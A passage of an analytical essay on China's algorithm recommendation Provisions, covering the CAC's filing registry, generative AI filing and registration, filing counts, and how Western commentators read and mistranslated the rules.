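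The 2018 regulation is the best guide to what Chinese regulators look for under this heading. A company has to assess, among other things, its checks on users' real identities, logs of what they post, protection of personal data, measures against unlawful content and arrangements for helping the police. It must also consider the risk of "losing control over social mobilization". Creemers concluded that the potential for destabilising public opinion was a key part of what the Chinese government meant by cybersecurity. The algorithm self-assessment is a different document, and Sheehan and Du could not tell how it defined 安全. They thought the term might be largely about control of public expression, but might also cover the misuse of generative AI or attacks designed to fool a model.

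Sheehan and Du compared the registry with model cards, short documents that describe an AI model's intended use, performance and limits. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto had proposed model cards as a step towards making machine learning more democratic. Both may cover a model's architecture, training data and use of sensitive data. But a model card typically reports how well a model performs, often separately for different demographic groups, so that readers can look for bias. The registry concentrates on 安全, and the public gets a much thinner version than the government gets. Chinese citizens can't use it to look for bias, and the party decides what counts as a risk.

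The closest legal parallel they found was the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires transparency and audits for recommendation algorithms. They wrote in December 2022, before it was clear what companies would disclose under the act, so they could not judge which system revealed more.

The CAC also may not have been able to do much with the information. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials in metaphors and simplified language. Still, Sheehan and Du thought even an imperfect registry was useful because it gave officials a rough map of the important algorithms and showed them what to ask for next. They compared the registry to China's early internet controls, which many people had called futile before the government gradually tightened them.

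### A notice or a licence?

The English word "filing" suggests a notice, which seems right for recommendation algorithms. Companies file after launching, and Bit Wise takes this as a sign that the drafters intended a simple registration. The Chinese wording also supports this reading. Article 24 uses 备案, a weaker word than 许可, the permit that Article 13 requires for news services.

Two later regulations reused the procedure. The rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, apply the same public-opinion test and require providers that meet it to file under the Provisions. They also extend the duty to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology to providers (Han Kun, 2023). Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once as the provider of its own app and website and once as a technical supporter for business customers. The interim measures on generative AI, which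 followed in August 2023, also refer companies to the Provisions for filing.

On paper, then, a company files a chatbot in much the same way as a video feed, but in practice the CAC set up a second procedure for generative AI, which Chinese lawyers call 大模型备案 ("large model filing"). Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several lawyers who had taken companies through it between April and June 2024. They described the original algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality. For generative AI, they said, officials tested the product before launch, sometimes over several rounds, and the company adjusted its model until the officials were satisfied.

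The Guangzhou guide describes a similar process. The company submits its blocked keywords, its test questions, and test accounts with and without its extra content moderation. Provincial officials test the service, and the CAC in Beijing reviews it again before issuing a number. A company that fails has to make changes and resubmit.

Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that lawyers had observed many AI firms only having to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, without needing a licence. Sheehan argued that regulators had made registration "more like a licensing regime" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

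For generative AI services that need the full filing, the evidence supports Sheehan's view. A company that can't launch until officials have tested its product needs their permission, whatever the procedure is called. Zhang's description better fits a lighter procedure, "registration" (登记) with the local CAC office, which is all an app needs if it only calls a model someone else has already filed. The Guangzhou guide doesn't require a security assessment report from such an app, though it apparently still has to provide test accounts. For a recommendation feed, the disagreement matters little. The lawyers' accounts are from 2024, and Bit Wise warns that they contradicted one another on some points and that the procedures kept changing.

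In May 2026, Sun (2026) described the generative AI procedure as a "survival condition" for companies in the Chinese market in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*. Sun calls 备案 "registration" and 登记 a "filing process", the reverse of the usage here. Readers comparing English sources need the Chinese terms to know which procedure an author means.

### How many entries

The procedures also have separate counts, which are easy to mix up. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives totals for generative AI as of 31 October 2026, which exclude recommendation algorithms such as Douyin's feed.

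| | Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Generative AI filing (大模型备案) | Generative AI registration (登记) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Recommendation and synthetic-media algorithms that meet the public-opinion test | Generative AI services that meet the same test | Apps that call a model already filed |
| Official tests before launch | Not required by the Provisions | Yes | Test accounts required |
| Total | No official figure found | 1,245 | 955 |

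The number of generative AI filings has grown quickly. Bit Wise gives 190 for August 2024, and Sun gives 748 for the end of 2025, when there were also 435 registrations. In September and October 2026, the CAC added 133 filings and local offices added 224 registrations.

Only partial figures exist for algorithm filings. After the first 30 algorithms, the CAC kept publishing lists, including one of 39 on 1 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. The consultancy Trivium China later gathered the CAC's records into one spreadsheet for its *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* reports that the spreadsheet contained 3,739 generative AI tools from about 2,353 companies as of April 2025, with another 250 to 300 added each month. This total is many times the number of generative AI filings at the time because it comes from the algorithm registry, which includes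 synthetic-media tools. It counts only generative tools, so it does not show how many feeds, rankings and dispatch systems companies have filed.

A full count may now be easier. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single system for algorithm, synthetic-media, generative AI and blockchain filings and shut down the old algorithm filing system, according to its notice of that day. The technology site IT之家 found that anyone can search the new site by company, filing name or number. The notice does not merge the filing procedures, so a company with a chatbot may still have to complete two.

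## How Western commentators read the rules

DigiChina published a translation of the draft Provisions the day they came out, along with comments by Helen Toner, Rogier Creemers and Paul Triolo. Reporters and lawyers who read no Chinese therefore had both the rules and expert opinions on them from the start.

### Who used the translation

Some writers named DigiChina or its experts, and others used wording from the translation. *China's draft algorithm regulations*, which Adams wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised Toner's and Creemers's comments and used phrases from the translation, such as "addiction or high-value consumption". It also repeated a mistake in the translation by saying that generated content must be "marked with an indicator", when the Chinese requires a conspicuous label. The mistake is stronger evidence of borrowing than the phrases are,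 because two translators may well choose the same words but seldom make the same error.

Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter article that thanked DigiChina for the translation, repeated another error. The CAC's filing form had a section on "algorithm tactics" that the user manual did not show, and the newsletter quoted Article 12 as a clue to what that section contained. The quotation included the phrase "content de-weighting", but the Chinese phrase is about removing duplicates. A reader could conclude from the English that companies had to tell the CAC how they push material down the rankings.

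Bundtzen (2022) wrote *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally* for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Bundtzen used DigiChina's awkward phrase "Socialist core value view" and listed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" among the rules in force, though only the draft contained that ban. The phrase about user tags appears in both DigiChina's August translation and Webster's January summary, which lists it as removed, so Bundtzen probably took it from one of them.

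The site Chinascope reproduced parts of the draft almost word for word, correcting "conform" to "conforming". Other writers used China Law Translate, whose wording is easy to tell apart:

| Chinese | DigiChina | China Law Translate |
|---|---|---|
| 社会主义核心价值观 | "Socialist core value view" | "Core Socialist Values" |
| 积极传播正能量 | "vigorously disseminate positive energy" | "actively transmit positive energy" |
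| 排序精选 | "ranking and selection" | "sequence refinement" |

Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* (2023) names China Law Translate as its source, and PYMNTS's *China's Antitrust Regulator Hones In on Algorithms* quotes the same translation. Sheehan and Du's article on the algorithm registry links to China Law Translate for the text of the rules and to DigiChina's expert comments for the duty to explain algorithms. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) uses DigiChina's phrase "mainstream value orientations" and China Law Translate's phrase "actively transmit positive energy" in the same sentence. Sheehan may have used both translations or made a new one.

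These traces show that people used DigiChina's text, including some who wrote for privacy lawyers and for specialists in online speech. They don't show how many readers it had, because a writer who paraphrased the translation or read it only for background would leave no trace. Adams and Bundtzen both relied on the translation but interpreted the rules differently. Adams presented them as a first for consumer privacy, while Bundtzen presented them as a new instrument of authoritarian control.

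### A model for other countries

Toner expected that if parts of the CAC's approach worked, other countries would probably adopt them. The Diplomat's *Understanding China’s Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) described the rules as an attempt to set standards in a field that most governments had left alone. The best argument for this reading is that the problems are not unique to China. Creemers told Schoenmakers in an interview, *How China Wants to Tame Tech’s Use of Algorithms* (2021), that the European Union's consumer protection was "not far removed" from China's because both faced the same problem and there were only so many solutions.

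Spandana Singh, an analyst at the American think tank New America, agreed in part. Writing in VentureBeat, Singh welcomed the duties to audit algorithms, explain them and let users turn them off. New America's Open Technology Institute had promoted many of these measures. Asia Society argued that many of the provisions were not inherently authoritarian and that democracies could test them.

Creemers also raised the main objection, which is that the rules leave out algorithms that government bodies use. Creemers saw this as part of a wider habit of strengthening people's rights against companies while avoiding strong rights against the state. Europeans, by contrast, can assert a right to privacy against anyone, including their governments. A country that copied the Provisions unchanged would protect people from algorithms used by shops and video apps, but not from those used by the police.

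Some of the duties would also be hard to apply in court. Adams asked how a judge would determine that an app had addicted someone, and what a plaintiff would have to prove about the cause. The final text doesn't help with either question.

Similarities between China's rules and laws elsewhere are weak evidence of copying. The European Commission proposed its Digital Services Act, which also covers recommendation algorithms, before the Chinese draft appeared.

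### From deletion to ranking

Chinese authorities had long removed material they disliked and produced their own. Creemers noticed that the draft also regulated how companies present and prioritise everything else. He told Schoenmakers that controlling what people published achieved a lot when information was scarce, but that there is now far more than anyone can read, so whoever decides what people see first has much of the influence.

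The CAC's explanation supports this reading. In a question-and-answer document that Pekingnology quotes, the regulator listed "ideological security" among the things that misused algorithms put at risk, along with social fairness and the rights of internet users. Singh, who liked the transparency rules, thought this side of the draft "extremely problematic". Engineers can tune a recommendation system to many values, and under the draft a government might for the first time dictate which ones.

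Bundtzen went further and warned that officials could use companies' logs and user tags to monitor the public mood. This is possible, because Article 28 requires providers to give inspectors technical help and data, but Bundtzen cites no case of it. Bundtzen also raises the fear that the party might have ByteDance favour a candidate on TikTok in a foreign election. The Provisions apply only to services in mainland China, so the party would have to put political pressure on the company to do this.

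This power may also be less new than it looks. Creemers said propaganda officials were already in constant contact with media organisations, often by phone, and told them what to prioritise. On this view, the rules mostly gave an existing practice a legal basis and a fixed procedure. They also cover much that has little to do with opinion, such as delivery riders' pay and prices for returning customers.

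Some critics made the draft sound stricter than it was. Singh wrote that companies would need the CAC's approval before deploying an algorithm that could influence public opinion, and Barrett (2021) reported much the same in *Beijing’s new algorithm laws are a global first*. In DigiChina's translation of the draft, companies must file within 10 working days of providing the service. Neither version of the Provisions required approval for a feed, though regulators did later test chatbots before launch.

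Bundtzen also drew a lesson for democracies, that a law against amplifying harmful content needs somebody to decide what is harmful, even if it claims to regulate only systems. A law could avoid this by slowing down all sharing equally, for example by removing the reshare button once a post has been passed on twice. Article 11 takes nearly the opposite approach by requiring approved content in prominent places.

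### Reining in the platforms

Triolo saw the draft as part of a wider campaign against large technology companies. Since 2016 Alibaba and Tencent had expanded into many businesses with little regulation, and their predatory practices had provoked a backlash. Xi Jinping had meanwhile begun to signal that private technology companies should benefit society as well as make profits. Triolo thought the draft showed these companies that regulators would now examine every part of the digital economy.

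Creemers called the campaign the "Great Rectification". Chinese contacts had explained a few years earlier that the government was holding back so as not to stifle young companies, and would regulate them once they could withstand it. Creemers added that regulators also had a less lofty motive, since a new field to police lets them ask for more staff, money and prestige.

The size of the fine weakens this reading, because even in the final text it is trivial for a company like Alibaba. Creemers mentioned a loophole that might have let the CAC multiply the fine by counting each affected customer as a separate infraction, but there is no sign that it has done so. Lian Jye Su of the research firm ABI Research told Barrett that ByteDance's whole business depended on recommendation systems, but he doubted that the rules would put such companies out of business. Su also pointed out that inspectors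 have no test for an algorithm comparable to crashing a car into a wall to see whether it is safe.

A year later, *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (McGregor, 2022) nevertheless called the big companies "clear losers". It reported that Neil Shen, founder of the investment firm Sequoia China, planned to put a new $9 billion fund into technologies such as AI and semiconductors while selling out of consumer companies like Meituan. Investors had many reasons to do that in 2022, and the Provisions were probably a minor one.

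Creemers thought the low fines were a warning and expected tougher legislation to follow, perhaps through the consumer protection law. The July 2026 draft revision of the parent Measures partly confirms that expectation, although it came five years later and not through the consumer protection law.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China did not choose between the readings, telling McGregor that half of the rules were "very forward-looking" consumer rights and the other half tightened control of content. That seems the fairest short description of the text, though the halves are not equally strong. A user who finds the option to turn off recommendations can change only one feed, while the rule on prominent content applies to what everybody sees.

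### Did companies hand over their secrets?

The sharpest dispute began when the CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings on 12 August 2022. Three days later, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) reported that the move "may end up compromising closely guarded corporate secrets". The article said it was unclear how much of their software the companies had shown regulators in private. In the full version, which TechCentral reprinted, Zhai Wei, a competition law specialist in Shanghai, said companies had given the CAC much more detail than it had published, including "some business secrets". Zhai added that the CAC required only basic information for now and might ask for more when investigating a suspected violation.

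The BBC's *Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government* repeated Zhai's remark about secrets but not the one about basic information. It also quoted Schaefer, who thought the published data was "surface level" and saw no sign that companies had submitted the algorithms themselves. A CNBC report, which NBC Chicago also carried, said it was unclear how much insight the regulator had into the algorithms' "inner workings". The Peak's newsletter item *China taps into tech algorithms* stated as fact that companies had "shared the inner workings".

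In *Don’t Assume China’s AI Regulations Are Just a Power Play*, published in *Lawfare*, Micah Musser of CSET argued that this coverage wrongly assumed the rules were mainly a pretext for "vacuuming up" technical information. According to a review of the filing portals, many key fields were optional, multiple-choice or limited to 500 characters. Musser thought such answers would hardly give away the "secret sauce", but granted that the government could demand the algorithms under its 2015 National Security Law.

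This is a little unfair to the three news organisations. They speculated about secrets, but none of them called the rules a pretext, and Bloomberg described their purpose as "curbing data abuse".

Musser's evidence about the forms is mostly sound. The review was probably Pekingnology's, which went through the user manual field by field. In the manual, the 500-character limit applied to the description of a product's functions, and the description of the algorithm was limited to 200 characters. Companies chose the algorithm's field of application from a menu and answered yes or no when asked whether it used biometric or identity data.

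But the forms also had room for much more detail, since the security self-assessment alone could be a file of up to 20 megabytes, enough for hundreds of pages. Pekingnology also described the questions about training data as optional, while Sheehan and Du, working from the same manual a few months later, treated them as required. One account must be wrong, unless the form changed in between.

Musser and Zhai may both be right, because a candid risk report can contain business secrets without containing source code. Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that a company had filed its code, and nobody outside the CAC and the companies seems to have read the self-assessments.

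The Provisions themselves let the state demand more than the filing form does, so Musser did not need to cite the National Security Law for that power. Article 28 requires companies to give inspectors the "necessary technical, data, etc., support and assistance". Article 29 obliges officials to protect the commercial secrets they learn, so the drafters evidently expected them to learn some. The filing form is therefore a poor measure of what the state can obtain.

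In the second half of the article, Musser responded to Karen Hao of the *Wall Street Journal*, who had read the breadth of the rules as a sign that officials wanted to "police algorithms directly" but lacked the expertise. Musser suggested other purposes. A crackdown had by then cut more than $1.1 trillion from the market value of China's six largest technology companies, and managers could not tell what the government would punish next. They could learn the government's priorities from published rules, which could change their behaviour without any fines. The rules might also guide provincial regulators, impress foreign governments, or show the public that the state was listening; 72 per cent of younger people wanted tighter regulation.

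Vague wording may also suit officials who know that they lack expertise and that the technology will change, because it lets them pick out the clearest abuses later. Musser compared this with the draft EU AI Act, which required training data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". No large dataset meets that standard, and Musser did not expect Europe to fine every company that fell short.

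The comparison helps explain the drafting but is less reassuring. Musser admitted that vague laws raise costs and invite abuse, and many critics of the Provisions fear a regulator free to choose whom to punish. Later events partly support both sides. The CAC's 2026 campaign on delivery and shopping platforms worked much as Musser described, with officials announcing priorities and companies adjusting before any reported fine. But the adjustments included changes to how algorithms allocate orders and set prices, which is fairly close to policing the algorithms directly.

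### A Chinese legal account

On 3 March 2022 the CAC published a legal commentary on the Provisions without naming an individual author. CSIS published it in English as *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*. The commentary describes filing as "flexible governance" that collects information, makes some of it public and encourages companies to govern themselves. Encouraging self-governance is close to Musser's argument, but the commentary lists collecting information first, and its author expected the filing system to need further refinement.

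The commentary says almost nothing about content. It attributes the special duties for services that can sway public opinion to "national security risks", and does not mention "mainstream values" or "positive energy". Because the CAC published the commentary, the omission is better evidence of how the CAC wished to present the rules than of their purpose. The author also made the same mistake as Bundtzen, quoting the draft's wording of Article 8 and citing the provision on grading algorithms by its old number, Article 19.

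Wang Ying, a legal scholar at Renmin University, chose a blunter title, *Shutting Algorithms into a Legal Cage*, for an essay on the platform problems that the rules address. Xiong, the IT professional who tested the off switch, hoped the Provisions would be a first step towards opening the "black box" of internet technology to regulators, a kind of access that Bloomberg had treated as a danger to companies.

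### Dismissal and alarm

In 2023 Sheehan complained that foreign commentary on Chinese AI rules tended to make one of two mistakes. Some dismissed the rules as meaningless because the party can ignore its own laws. Others used them as a political prop. Sheehan's example was Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival write the rules for AI. Sheehan argued that neither group was reading the actual requirements, although other governments could learn from the disclosure forms and audits even if they rejected the censorship.

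The complaint doesn't apply to Singh, Bundtzen and Musser, who had all engaged with the requirements despite making some mistakes. In a later paper, Sheehan identified another misconception, that the rules are edicts from the top. Mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and company researchers did much to shape them, as the history of the article on riders shows. Asia Society's paper, by contrast, explains the language of the rules largely by Xi Jinping's wish for patriarchal control. That wish may explain the phrase "positive energy", but it does little to explain the article on riders.

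By 2026 dismissal of the rules had become rarer, at least in the commentary considered here. Sun takes the system seriously, describing filing as a "survival condition" for AI companies. So does Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a summary of a press article on the registry. It uses the phrase "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", as DigiChina does, but its subject is AI tools and the risks their developers must rule out, rather than feeds, riders and off switches.

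Some Western commentators still cite Chinese rules as a warning to Americans. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, urge Washington to contest international standards before Beijing's approach spreads. They explain that a Chinese standard has developers sample 4,000 items from a body of training data and reject the source if more than five per cent are "illegal and negative". They also mention that developers in China must list a model in a public registry of algorithms before launching it. But they never name the Provisions, which created the registry, or discuss what the rules offer workers and consumers.

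Wong and Fedasiuk's fear is also largely a prediction. They point to China's joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and to efforts to translate Chinese technical standards for Southeast Asia, but they name no country that has set up an algorithm registry like China's.
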